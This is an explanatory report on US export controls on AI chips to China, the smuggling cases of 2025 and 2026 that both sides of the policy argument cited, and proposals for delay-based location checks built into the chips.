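# How AI chip smuggling to China was used to argue for both tighter and looser export controls

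## The export controls and the people who argued over them

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China. Some of those chips have reached Chinese users anyway. Some Americans argued that the government should therefore enforce the rules more strictly, if necessary with technology inside the chips, while others argued that it should let American companies sell more to China. The dispute peaked in 2025, when the second Trump administration tightened some controls and dropped others, and it changed direction in 2026.

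### The chips and the rules

An AI accelerator is a processor that does a very large number of simple calculations at the same time. Most of the accelerators in this report are graphics processing units (GPUs) that the American company Nvidia designs and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures. To train a large model, a developer runs thousands of them together for weeks or months. Running the finished model takes far fewer chips per answer, but still a great many when millions of people use it. A developer with weaker chips can partly compensate by using more of them, though this takes more electricity and engineering work. A developer with too few chips of any kind has to train smaller models and serve fewer customers. Smuggling could therefore make a considerable difference if it supplied a steady flow of full servers rather than a few GPUs at a time.

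The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, issued the first broad rules on 7 October 2022. It added advanced chips, and computers containing them, to the list of goods that need a licence for China. It also restricted the machines that make advanced chips, to hinder China from producing its own. In its announcement, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), BIS gave military and human-rights reasons, saying that China was using such technology to develop weapons, speed up military decisions and surveil its citizens. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) also describes a wider aim of keeping the American lead in chips and AI and slowing the growth of Chinese competitors. Controls that fail to keep every chip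 from the Chinese army may still serve this wider aim by slowing down China's AI companies.

The 2022 rule restricted chips based partly on how fast they exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia soon reduced that speed and lawfully sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model. BIS decided that such chips were nearly as good for training as the ones it had restricted, and on 17 October 2023 it changed the rule's criteria.

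In the new version, according to analysts at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), BIS dropped the link speed and used a score for how much calculation the chip does per second, along with that score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, which BIS calls performance density. A data-centre chip needs a full licence if it scores 4,800 or more, or if it scores at least 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92. A chip that scores 2,400 on 400 square millimetres of silicon has a density of 6 and needs the full licence. If the chip has the same score but an area of 800 square millimetres, its density is 3 and the exporter faces only a lighter, faster procedure. The density test covers efficient modern chips that a buyer could otherwise buy in large quantities. Within weeks, Nvidia responded with the H20, a chip cut down to fit under the new limits but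 with fast memory that suits it to running models. Much of the argument in 2025 was about the H20.

The 2023 rule also extended the licence requirement to 43 more countries and to Chinese companies abroad. In *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), BIS announced a worldwide licence requirement for buyers whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in China or another country under a US arms embargo.

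### How a licence works, and who checks

A licence is government permission for a particular export. The seller applies to BIS, and officials from the departments of Defense, State and Energy can review the application alongside Commerce. Each department recommends approval, denial or return without action, according to *Export Controls* (2025), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO). If they disagree, the case moves up through a dispute process. BIS can also carry out end-use checks, sending someone to inspect the buyer before it grants the licence and again after delivery to see whether the goods are where they should be.

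Whether BIS grants a licence depends largely on the standard of review. CSET gives examples for the H100, a full-strength Nvidia chip, under the 2023 rule. BIS would probably refuse a licence for a buyer in China or for a Saudi subsidiary of the Chinese company Alibaba, but would probably approve one for a Saudi subsidiary of the French company OVHcloud. A German subsidiary of Tencent, another Chinese company, would get a case-by-case review. An administration can therefore loosen the controls by granting licences, without any new law. It can also halt trade by leaving applications unprocessed. Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* describes a months-long pause that began soon after the Trump administration took office in 2025, when licensing officers were told to stop processing all applications.

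The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is small for the job of enforcing the chip controls. Its *Fiscal Year 2026 President's Budget Request* (2025) puts the whole bureau at $191 million and 585 positions. Enforcement accounted for $86 million and 247 of those positions, including about 150 criminal investigators, and the same people also pursue illegal exports to Russia, weapons programmes and much else. BIS had 12 export control officers in ten cities abroad. One of those cities was Singapore, but none was in Malaysia or Thailand, which smugglers have often named as false destinations. Each field agent carried 23 cases on average, compared with 6 to 10 for agents doing similar work at the FBI and Homeland Security Investigations.

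Outside evidence also suggests that BIS is overworked, a claim the bureau has a reason to make when it asks for money. GAO found that enforcement positions grew from 171 in 2013 to 247 in 2024, while the licensing side barely grew. More than half of the bureau's new positions went to a different task, keeping risky foreign technology out of American supply chains. GAO also found that BIS had made no comprehensive workforce plan since 2016, so it is hard to say how many people the job needs. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, cites a congressional report that BIS once had one in-house Mandarin speaker, and later two.

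Congress has since given BIS more money. In *FY27 BIS Budget*, Kessler (2026), who heads the bureau, testified that enforcement had $122 million, 299 positions and 25 officials overseas, but still called its resources "spread too thin" and asked for $301 million. Peters (2026), the bureau's head of enforcement, told Congress in *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement* that the maximum financial penalty is also too low to deter smugglers. It is twice the value of the illegal sale or about $374,000, whichever is higher. By a rough calculation, a smuggler who makes a profit of half the value of each shipment, and pays the full fine when caught, still makes money overall unless officials catch about one shipment in five. Prison and the seizure of goods increase the risk, but only for people and property within reach of American courts.

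### Four routes to the same computing power

Talk of chips "leaking" to China often lumps together four practices that had different legal positions in 2025.

Smuggling means shipping physical chips in deliberate breach of the export rules. It is the criminal form of diversion, which covers any controlled chip that ends up with a user or in a country its export was not authorised for. In recent prosecutions, according to *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*, a guide for companies by the law firm Morrison Foerster, a front company typically orders chips for a supposed customer in Thailand or Malaysia, someone changes the labels or the paperwork, and a freight forwarder sends the goods on to China.

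Sales to Chinese-owned firms outside China were illegal without a licence, but by 2025 some sellers may have doubted this. In May 2025 the administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a January 2025 regulation that had limited chip exports to most of the world. This raised the question of whether a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary, for example, could now buy chips without a licence. Quartz (2026), drawing on Reuters, reported that it was unclear whether Chinese firms had used the opening to acquire Blackwell chips, which are one generation newer than the H100, without licences. On 31 May 2026 BIS issued guidance that the licence requirement still applied. The law firm Greenberg Traurig traces the requirement to November 2023. That supports BIS's position, because the requirement would then predate the AI Diffusion Rule, but BIS still took a year to clarify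 it. Holland & Knight (2026) point out that the guidance also let "bona fide operators" of data centres keep using the chips they had, without defining the phrase.

In 2025 it was broadly legal for a Chinese developer to rent Nvidia chips from a non-Chinese company with a data centre in, for example, Malaysia, and use them over the internet. The developer got much the same benefit as from owning the chips, but this was not diversion, because the chips stayed where the exporter was allowed to send them. Any count of evasion in 2025 that included rented chips therefore included lawful business. CSET had pointed out this gap in the controls in 2023. The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 for a bill to bring remote access expressly under export control law, and BIS issued an interim final rule in November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU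 Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply "significant" computing power to companies with Chinese headquarters.

The last route is to get a foreign factory to make the chips. Huawei, the Chinese technology company at the centre of China's effort to replace Nvidia, reportedly used shell companies to get TSMC to make about two million pieces of silicon for its Ascend AI chips. *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, gives that figure. Huawei's scheme was also illegal, because since 2020 American controls have covered chips that foreign factories make for Huawei with American technology. TSMC stopped production when it discovered the deception. A location check inside Nvidia's products would not stop this,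 because the chips are Huawei's own. Since TSMC made the silicon, the chips are also poor evidence of what Chinese factories can make without outside help.

### Two camps, and many people in neither

Supporters of the enforcement reading argue that the controls are worth having, that smugglers are evading them, and that the government should therefore enforce them better. This view had support from both parties in Congress. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, objected to chip sales in 2025, and so did senior Democratic senators. Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, wrote joint letters on chip technology and China with the Republicans Josh Hawley and Jim Banks. These members saw a military threat, and some also disliked the administration bargaining over security rules in trade talks. Think-tank researchers supplied much of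 the detailed argument, and several had a professional stake in it. In *Export Control Loopholes*, McGuire (2025), who had worked on such policies at the White House and the State Department, described chip controls as among the most powerful tools the United States has against China. Among AI companies, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, publicly backed strict controls. It had a commercial interest as well as a security argument, since its Chinese competitors need the same chips.

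The case for looser controls is that the existing ones miss their aim and strengthen Chinese chipmakers, so American companies should be free to sell. Nvidia had the most money at stake. Jensen Huang, its chief executive at the time, said in May 2025 that the restrictions had cut Nvidia's share of the Chinese market nearly in half. He resigned in November 2026, according to Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026). The Semiconductor Industry Association, the trade body for American chip companies, represented firms with a similar interest in foreign sales. Some White House advisers, notably President Trump's AI adviser David Sacks, wanted exports because they hoped developers everywhere would build on American technology and come to depend on it. Some trade scholars added that lost sales leave American firms with less to spend on research, and that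 a cut-off market gives Chinese rivals both customers and a reason to improve.

Many people fit neither camp. Axios (2025) reported that Sydney Kamlager-Dove, a House Democrat, supported a bigger BIS budget but said that controls alone would not win the AI race, and objected to cuts in research funding. The administration asked Congress for the largest budget increase in BIS's history and, two months later, approved the H20 for China. These decisions conflict less than they seem to. Chung (2025), in *To Win the AI Race, Bolster Export Control Enforcement With Intelligence*, argued that selling some chips makes enforcement more important, because officials then have to check who receives them and what else is in the shipment. Chung also blamed some of the hesitation on the Commerce Department's dual duty to promote and restrict American exports.

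People used the same leaks to support opposite remedies. The CSIS scholars cite smuggled Nvidia servers and Huawei's shell companies to show that controls on small, easily hidden goods can delay China only briefly. They want public money for American chip research, but their diagnosis supports the case for selling chips to China just as well. In CyberScoop's *We're only seeing the tip of the chip-smuggling iceberg*, Jack Burnham of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish think tank, cites the same kind of traffic through Southeast Asia to call for more agents, tougher checks on buyers and more prosecutions. Huang said in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". That denial conflicts with the claim that smuggling has made the controls pointless, since if hardly any chips got through, the controls were at least keeping chips out.

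Evidence of smuggling does not by itself show whether export controls should be tighter or looser. It supports stricter enforcement if so few chips are smuggled, or the gaps can be closed so cheaply, that the remaining shortage still hurts Chinese developers. It supports selling chips to China if smuggling will continue however much BIS spends on enforcement, or if the shortage mainly helps Huawei.

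## The diversion cases both camps had in front of them

Most of the evidence about chip smuggling that Americans argued over in 2025 came from six episodes. Only one had produced a guilty plea by the end of the year. The evidence for the other five consisted of untried criminal charges, a congressional investigation and one newspaper's reporting. Some of the most quoted figures also included attempted exports, and officials had stopped a good part of those.

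### DeepSeek's chips and the Singapore charges

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that performed nearly as well as the best American models on mathematics and programming tests. The company said it had trained R1's base model on 2,048 H800 chips, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023. Alexandr Wang, who then ran the American data company Scale AI, said that month he understood DeepSeek to have about 50,000 of the restricted H100s, but he gave no public evidence. R1's performance could not show whether he was right, because the H800 calculates about as fast as the H100.

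The two camps' arguments depended on different answers about which chips DeepSeek had used. If DeepSeek had told the truth about using H800s, a Chinese developer had nearly caught up on hardware that was legal when Nvidia sold it, and people who wanted looser controls could say that the limits had mostly led Chinese engineers to work more efficiently. If DeepSeek had secretly relied on H100s, its success showed how much American chips were worth to China and how poorly officials were enforcing the controls. The H800 account gives little support for hiring more investigators, since BIS had already changed the rule that allowed those sales.

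On 27 February 2025, prosecutors in Singapore charged three men, two Singaporeans and a Chinese citizen, with fraud, accusing them of lying to suppliers about who would finally receive servers. A few days later K. Shanmugam, Singapore's minister for home affairs and law, said the American companies Dell and Supermicro had supplied the servers to firms in Singapore, which had sent them on to Malaysia. He said the servers might contain Nvidia chips and that investigators did not know whether Malaysia was their final destination. The authorities valued the transactions at about $390 million.

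That sum is more than twice the $160 million in the largest American case of 2025, but it measures something different. Singapore does not generally enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, so its prosecutors charged the men under ordinary fraud law with deceiving a supplier. A conviction would establish that they had lied about the customer, but not that any chips reached China. The broadcaster CNA reported a connection to DeepSeek, but prosecutors did not include it in the charges. In mid-2025 the court postponed the case to let investigators gather more evidence, some of it from abroad.

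The charges drew attention to Nvidia's accounts, in which the company attributed almost a fifth of its revenue to Singapore. That share was based on where customers were billed, and many multinational companies do their purchasing through Singapore. Nvidia said that less than 2 per cent of its sales physically went there. People who already suspected large-scale smuggling saw the billing figure as a sign of the missing chips, but it does not measure diversion. It was still reasonable for American officials to ask where the remaining goods had gone.

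On 16 April 2025 the House Select Committee on China published an investigation called *DeepSeek Unmasked*. In the committee's *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), its chairman, John Moolenaar, and its senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, called DeepSeek a serious threat to national security. Much of their case was unrelated to chips, including accusations that the company passed American users' data to the Chinese Communist Party and slanted its answers to suit party propaganda.

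The House committee's accusations about hardware were less precise than the headlines. MLex's *House report says DeepSeek is national security threat* (2025) reports that the committee said DeepSeek had used thousands of Nvidia chips and that Jensen Huang had directed Nvidia to design a chip that could get around the controls. DeepSeek itself had claimed to use thousands of Nvidia chips. Designing a chip to fit under a legal limit may undermine the limit's purpose, but it is lawful and is not diversion. Claims Journal's *DeepSeek Poses ‘Profound’ Security Threat, US House Panel Claims* (2025) reports that the committee also obtained corporate filings and used them to argue that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, controlled the firm within a network that had links to state-connected hardware distributors. Such links make illicit supply more plausible, but they don't show that a purchase took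 place.

The House Select Committee on China wrote to Nvidia on the day it published its report, asking for information about chip sales. The law firm Mintz (2025) describes the letter as dealing with DeepSeek's "potential use" of Nvidia's chips. Nine days later the committee dropped that caution, writing in its weekly newsletter, *The Select* (2025), that its report had revealed that Nvidia chips "were illicitly diverted" to DeepSeek through shell companies and outside vendors. Nvidia responded to the investigation by saying that it followed the government's instructions on what it could sell and where.

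Supporters of stricter enforcement quickly took up the report. The committee itself recommended strengthening existing controls and rewarding people who report violations. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, in *Probing DeepSeek’s Success, House Select Committee on China Opens Investigation into Nvidia* (2025), discussed the affair alongside media reports that several DeepSeek researchers had earlier ties to the Chinese military. These reported ties matter to the argument because they make even a modest number of chips look dangerous.

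The allegation that DeepSeek trained on smuggled chips remains unproved. The Justice Department did not name the company when it announced the three American prosecutions that followed in 2025. In early 2026 Reuters reported a new version of the claim, that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Blackwell chips. The Wire China, a magazine on Chinese business, points out that this claim came from one anonymous senior official in the Trump administration. The official may have intelligence that the government has not published, but outsiders cannot check it.

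Moolenaar later wrote to the Commerce Department about documents that Nvidia had handed over. According to the House Select Committee on China, they showed that Nvidia had given DeepSeek "extensive technical support". That support fits DeepSeek's account that it bought H800s lawfully at least as well as it fits smuggling. Moolenaar's argument no longer depended on smuggling, however. He concluded from the documents that the government should strictly enforce its condition that H200s sold to China serve no military purpose, even if that stopped the sales altogether.

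### The Financial Times and the billion dollars

On 24 July 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Chinese buyers had obtained at least $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips in the three months after the Trump administration stopped sales of the H20 in April. Its reporters relied on sales contracts, company filings and people with direct knowledge of the deals. The most popular product was the B200, a Blackwell chip that had never been legal to export to China. The newspaper found no sign that Nvidia knew of the trade.

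This kind of market could leave a paper trail because the American prohibition applies mainly to those who send the chips. Lawyers told the newspaper that a company inside China could buy and resell them lawfully under Chinese rules if it had paid the import duties. Distributors therefore had little reason to hide from their customers, and reporters could see contracts and prices that American investigators would struggle to get with a subpoena. However, a contract in China documents a sale there and usually does not show who exported the chips or what route they took. No court has examined the total either. SlashGear's *Feds Accuse Texas Company Of Sending American AI Tech To China* nevertheless repeated it as roughly a billion dollars of chips that had gone to China illegally, without mentioning that the figure covered three months.

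The report was awkward for Nvidia because Huang had said in May that there was no evidence of diversion. The company now replied that building data centres from smuggled products was a losing proposition, because it gave service and support only to authorised buyers. This claim is weaker than Huang's and easier to defend, since smuggled chips may well break down sooner and run less efficiently without the maker's help. But Chinese customers were reportedly paying well above American prices for the chips, which suggests they expected to be able to use them.

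Both camps could also use the timing to support their case. Supporters of enforcement could argue that a billion dollars' worth of chips in three months showed how easily a determined buyer could get the best American hardware. Opponents of the controls could reply that cutting off a legal product had pushed customers into an illegal market. The evidence for the opponents' argument is weak, because Chinese buyers already wanted chips better than the H20 before April, and there is no estimate for the three months before the cut-off to compare with the *Financial Times* figure.

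### Three American prosecutions

In August 2025 federal authorities in California arrested Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang, two Chinese citizens who ran ALX Solutions. Prosecutors allege in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint* that the pair exported tens of millions of dollars' worth of AI chips without licences between October 2022 and July 2025. The company was founded shortly after BIS began requiring those licences. The authorities did not say how many chips were exported.

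Export records show a shipment in December 2024 and at least 20 earlier ones to freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia, but prosecutors say that ALX never received payment from any of the businesses it was supposedly exporting to. Companies in Hong Kong and China paid it instead, including one that sent $1 million in January 2024. Investigators also say they found messages on the defendants' phones about avoiding the export laws. If the records are accurate, this is strong circumstantial evidence, but it comes from a complaint, in which an investigator swears to facts that justify an arrest. The defendants had entered no plea when the department announced the case.

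Nvidia presented the arrests as proof that smuggling is not worth attempting, saying that even small exporters faced thorough scrutiny. But if the allegations in the complaint are true, a small firm shipped controlled chips for most of three years before anyone was arrested, which is closer to what advocates of a larger BIS had been saying.

The next case, a Florida indictment of Hon Ning Ho, Brian Raymond, Cham Li and Jing Chen, became public on 20 November 2025. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) describes four alleged exports through Malaysia and Thailand. Two took 400 A100s, an Nvidia model from 2020, to China between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped the other two, which would have delivered 50 H200s and ten supercomputers containing H100s. Prosecutors say the group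 received more than $3.89 million from China and made its purchases through a Florida company that had "Realtor" in its name but had never handled any property.

Raymond's alleged part in the scheme matters more to the policy argument than the 400 chips do. The indictment describes him as the owner of a distributor licensed to sell Nvidia's products (Fortune, 2025). Nvidia had often defended its record by saying it sold mainly to well-known partners who helped it comply with the rules. That defence is weaker if an approved reseller may have been supplying the smugglers, although an indictment does not prove that one did.

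The Edge Singapore reported that Moolenaar called the case the "latest example" of Chinese attempts to flout the controls and said it showed the need for a law requiring location verification in powerful chips. The Florida allegations support this only in part. The chips that got through were five-year-old models, so a requirement for newly exported chips would not have covered them. Investigators had stopped the H100s and H200s without location verification.

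Operation Gatekeeper, which the Justice Department made public in Houston on 8 December 2025, was the largest of the three prosecutions and the only one of the six episodes in which anyone had admitted guilt by then. Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, had pleaded guilty on 10 October to smuggling and unlawful export. According to the department's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*, Hsu and others "exported and attempted to export" at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025, using false paperwork about the goods and their recipients. They received more than $50 million by wire from China.

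Some accounts left out the important words "attempted to export." CyberScoop wrote that Hsu's company had sold $160 million worth of chips to Chinese businesses. The Wire China, citing court papers, reports that $160 million was the approximate price of more than 7,000 chips that Hsu initially agreed to buy from Lenovo. His first purchase, for $10.8 million, was 60 circuit boards holding up to eight H100s each, or at most 480 chips. Those boards reached Hong Kong. His second order was for 2,400 chips at $55.6 million, and federal agents intercepted the first part of it in February 2025. Other shipments left the country and probably went on to China.

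Agents seized more than $50 million worth of chips in all. Hsu may not have completed all the purchases he agreed to, so the remaining $110 million of the $160 million did not necessarily get through. The public record indicates that several hundred chips were delivered and that an unknown number more probably were.

Prosecutors also charged two other businessmen, Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan. They accuse Gong of having workers disguise chips for export, and Yuan of helping to organise inspections of the goods and discussing a false story to tell the authorities. Both men pleaded not guilty, and Hsu's plea does not prove the charges against them. The evidence includes a sting in which agents removed a stock of chips from a warehouse in May 2025. The buyers apparently believed thieves had taken the chips, and an associate paid a $1 million ransom into an account the government controlled.

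Lenovo was in a different position from the distributor in Florida. Nothing in the court documents suggests that it took part, and the company says Hsu lied to it about his identity and customers. Erich Grunewald, who studies chip smuggling at the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told The Wire China that Nvidia could check its own customers perfectly and still lose chips to smugglers if a server company did not do the same. He also noted that the investigation had depended on someone coming forward without a reward, and pointed to a bipartisan bill that would pay people who do so. This is a more modest proposal than putting new technology in every chip, and the Houston case supports it rather well.

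Lennart Heim, an independent policy analyst, asked how many similar schemes had gone undetected inside the United States, where investigators are far more active than in Southeast Asia. But he doubted that operations of this size could supply a leading developer, which needs hundreds of thousands of chips, and thought that a few thousand might suit a research institute or a military user running simulations. How serious the case looks therefore depends on which purpose of the controls one considers. Seven thousand chips would hardly change the competition between AI companies, but they could make a difference to a weapons laboratory unless Nvidia, which has a commercial interest in the matter, is right that China's armed forces have plenty of domestic chips and would be foolish to depend on American ones.

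### The Houston case after the H200 decision

Hours after the Justice Department announced the Gatekeeper charges, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell H200s to vetted customers in China. That morning, Nicholas Ganjei, the US attorney in Houston, had called the smuggled chips "the building blocks of AI superiority". Critics of the sales could quote the administration's own prosecutors on the danger, while supporters could say that legal sales would take business away from smugglers. The Wire China thought this plausible for the H200, though it would not reduce demand for banned Blackwell chips.

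The decision also caused problems for the prosecution. Lawyers for one of the two defendants argued that records of Trump's dealings with Nvidia and China might help prove their client's innocence, and in June 2026 Judge Kenneth Hoyt ordered prosecutors to hand over internal White House material. Bloomberg Tax's *Trump’s China-Nvidia Dealing Threatens DOJ Chip Smuggling Trial* (2026) reported that the judge had indicated he would dismiss the case if they refused. Prosecutors replied that the communications were privileged and that the chips had still required a licence when the defendants allegedly moved them. They seem to be right about the licence, since permission to sell a product in 2026 does not cover an export from 2025. But the later permission might still lead a jury to doubt that the chips were dangerous.

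According to Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026), Hoyt withdrew the order on 15 June, the day the trial was due to start, and delayed the trial without setting a new date. The episode shows that selling controlled chips gives accused smugglers an argument, a drawback neither camp had said much about in 2025.

More cases followed in 2026, too late to influence the decisions made in 2025. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reported in October that a contractor linked to Supermicro had pleaded guilty to export conspiracy and other charges. Yang's *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* (2026) begins with Megaspeed, a Singapore start-up that became the centre of a separate affair. The U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than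 $300 Million* (2026) announced charges against the owner of another company near Los Angeles over servers worth almost twice the Gatekeeper total. Those charges, too, are so far unproven.

| Became public | Case | Reported scale | Kind of evidence | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to April 2025 | DeepSeek's chips | Thousands of Nvidia chips, at least some possibly lawful | House committee report, statements by officials and executives | Unproved |
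| February 2025 | Singapore fraud case | About $390 million of servers sent to Malaysia | Criminal charges | Postponed in mid-2025 |
| July 2025 | *Financial Times* investigation | At least $1 billion of chips in three months | Contracts, filings, interviews | Untested in court |
| August 2025 | ALX Solutions, California | Tens of millions of dollars | Criminal complaint | Two people charged, August 2025 |
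| November 2025 | Florida case | 400 A100s exported; H100 systems and 50 H200s stopped | Indictment | Four people charged, November 2025 |
| December 2025 | Operation Gatekeeper, Texas | At least $160 million exported or attempted; over $50 million seized | Guilty pleas by Hsu and Hao Global; charges against Gong and Yuan | Hsu due for sentencing in February 2026; trial of Gong and Yuan postponed in June 2026 |

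## The argument for enforcement built into the chips

According to prosecutors, smugglers in 2025 relied mostly on false paperwork, which worked because nobody could check where a chip was after the seller shipped it. Supporters of stricter enforcement argued that the government should require such a check. They reasoned that smuggling was large enough to matter, that the controls still held China back, that BIS could not track chips with paperwork and a small staff, and that technology could do much of the tracking instead. Industry objected most to the last claim.

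### Why supporters wanted a check

An early estimate from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, put the number of controlled GPUs smuggled into China in 2024 at about 100,000, with a range from tens of thousands to a million depending on the model's assumptions. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* previewed the estimate in May 2025. *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act*, a briefing from the CAIS Action Fund, the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety, gives a figure of 140,000 chips worth $5 billion to $7 billion, without a range for the number of chips.

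Supporters did not need an exact number, because they expected the check to be cheap. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper by Brass and Aarne for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), puts the cost of a software system at under $1 million for several years. That looks optimistic next to another IAPS estimate, cited in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, of 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. But the second order in the Houston case was worth $55.6 million, so even the higher figure would be a reasonable price for stopping one such order a year, provided that the chips gave China something it could not easily replace.

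The CAIS Action Fund argued that Huawei could make only 200,000 AI chips a year, while estimated Chinese demand for the H20 alone was 1.8 million. If these figures are roughly right, a smuggled Nvidia chip adds to China's supply rather than just replacing one Huawei would have sold. This part of the argument weakens as Huawei's output grows.

Senator Tom Cotton, the Arkansas Republican who introduced the Chip Security Act in the Senate in May 2025, said that keeping advanced chips from China's Communists "isn't about business, it's a national security issue". The CAIS Action Fund's main military example is an American company that paid $140 million because the Chinese military had used its chip software in simulations of hypersonic missiles. The case shows that China's armed forces want American technology, but it fits the proposal badly because a location check on a GPU would not have affected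 the use of that software.

Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, another think tank, told AI Frontiers that BIS had no reliable way to know where chips ended up after the first export. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, called smuggling to China "just a fact" and worried that the cases his agents caught were only "the tip of the iceberg". The 2025 cases support the claim that ordinary enforcement misses a lot, but not that it cannot work, since agents intercepted shipments in Florida and Texas.

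The House version of the bill came from Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, and Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former physicist who had designed chips. Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi of the House Select Committee on China joined them. Foster said that "we have the technical tools" to keep the technology out of the wrong hands, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* (2025) cited a small team of software engineers who had built a working location check for Nvidia's H100 in a few weeks, using software that anyone could obtain.

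### How a delay check works

GPS is an unreliable way to locate a chip, because its signals often fail to get through the walls of a data centre and researchers have built equipment for about $200 that fakes them. Internet addresses are unreliable too, because an owner can route traffic through another country. Most supporters therefore favoured a check based on how long signals take to travel.

A landmark, which is a trusted server at a known location, sends the chip a challenge, such as a new random number. The chip signs the challenge with a secret key that its manufacturer installed, and sends the result back. The server checks the signature to confirm which chip replied, and measures how long the exchange took. Since no signal travels faster than light, that time sets an upper limit on the distance to the chip.

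Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in a fibre-optic cable. If the reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the server sent the challenge, the signal averaged 5 milliseconds each way, so the chip is at most 5 × 200 = 1,000 km away. Suppose the server is in Singapore and the chip's owner claims it is in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km away. The nearest Chinese province, the island of Hainan, is almost 2,000 km from Singapore. The chip therefore cannot be in China, though it could be in Singapore or Sumatra instead of Kuala Lumpur.

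A fast reply can clear a chip of suspicion, but a slow one cannot establish that the chip is in China, because internet traffic takes detours and waits in queues. A chip in Kuala Lumpur might take 30 milliseconds to answer a signal from Singapore, which would only place it within 3,000 km of Singapore, an area that includes much of southern China. Brass and Aarne give an average round trip of about 356 milliseconds between Seoul and Shanghai, slightly longer than between Seoul and Bratislava, even though Bratislava is about nine times as far away.

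The check is also harder near China's borders. Seoul is about 600 km from the Chinese port of Qingdao, so a chip's reply would have to reach a server in Seoul in less than 6 milliseconds to rule out Qingdao. An unsigned technical memo, also called *Location Verification for AI Chips*, suggests placing more landmarks in such areas and having several of them test the same chip, which must then be where their circles overlap. Each landmark would send about 20 signals and keep the fastest result, because congestion can only slow a signal. Officials would treat a chip as suspicious only if bad readings continued for hours or days.

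The Foundation for American Innovation gives a median error of about 60 miles for this method and calls that enough for "near perfect country-level accuracy". That claim is too strong, because half of the estimates are off by more than that, and the best published results come from Europe and the United States, where there are many servers and good connections. The claim is reasonable for a data centre in Brazil, but it would need testing for one in Taiwan or northern Vietnam.

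A delay check also cannot show who is using a chip. A Malaysian data centre could pass the check every day while renting all its chips to a developer in China. A chip that is switched off or in a crate does not respond, so the check's value depends on what the seller or the government does about chips that stop responding.

### What smugglers could do about it, and what inspectors could add

In *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, a Heritage Foundation commentary, Dorsey (2026) wrote that attackers can add delay to a signal but cannot remove it. A smuggler who adds delay enlarges the circle of possible locations, which looks suspicious. This is true if the server assumes that signals travel at the highest speed physics allows. But real connections are slower, and a system that aims for an accuracy of 60 miles has to use typical speeds. It may have learned, for example, that a reply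 in 10 milliseconds usually comes from 500 km away, not 1,000.

A smuggler can take advantage of this by leasing "dark fibre", which is cable that carries no other traffic. The chip then answers faster than the system expects and appears closer than it is. Brass and Aarne estimate that a line of about 100 km, from the Russian territory of Kaliningrad to Gdansk in Poland, would cost between $7,800 and $117,000 a month. At the prices in the Houston case, the higher figure would buy about five H100s. That cost might discourage someone with a few dozen chips, but not someone with several thousand.

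The system's operator could defeat dark fibre by assuming that signals travel at the full speed of light in a vacuum, but many honest owners would then fail the check. Brass and Aarne experimented with real connection times and thought that, under this assumption, perhaps more than half of the chips that really were nearby would answer too slowly to prove it. An operator therefore has to choose between a system that is easier to fool and one that produces many false alarms. Supporters who promised both high accuracy and strong resistance to cheating did not address this trade-off.

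Copying the secret key would be a more serious attack. A computer in Malaysia with the key of a chip in China could answer for it, and the delay would look normal. James Petrie, a chip security specialist at the Future of Life Institute, told AI Frontiers that Nvidia's key is on the chip, where it is very small and difficult to remove. But Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that someone who physically holds the chip may still be able to extract the key. Since each chip has its own key, a smuggler would have to extract each one separately, which seems more practical for a government laboratory than for a trading company in California. Tee and Happel propose recognising each GPU by small differences in its hardware, and in small tests their method identified chips with up to 100 per cent accuracy.

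Brass and Aarne accept that skilled and determined opponents could probably get around a delay check. They compare it to an email spam filter, which is worth having because it stops the many senders who make little effort. The comparison fits the known cases fairly well, since nothing in the public record suggests that the people charged in 2025 could have extracted a cryptographic key. But if the check became mandatory, large buyers in China would have a reason to pay someone who could extract one.

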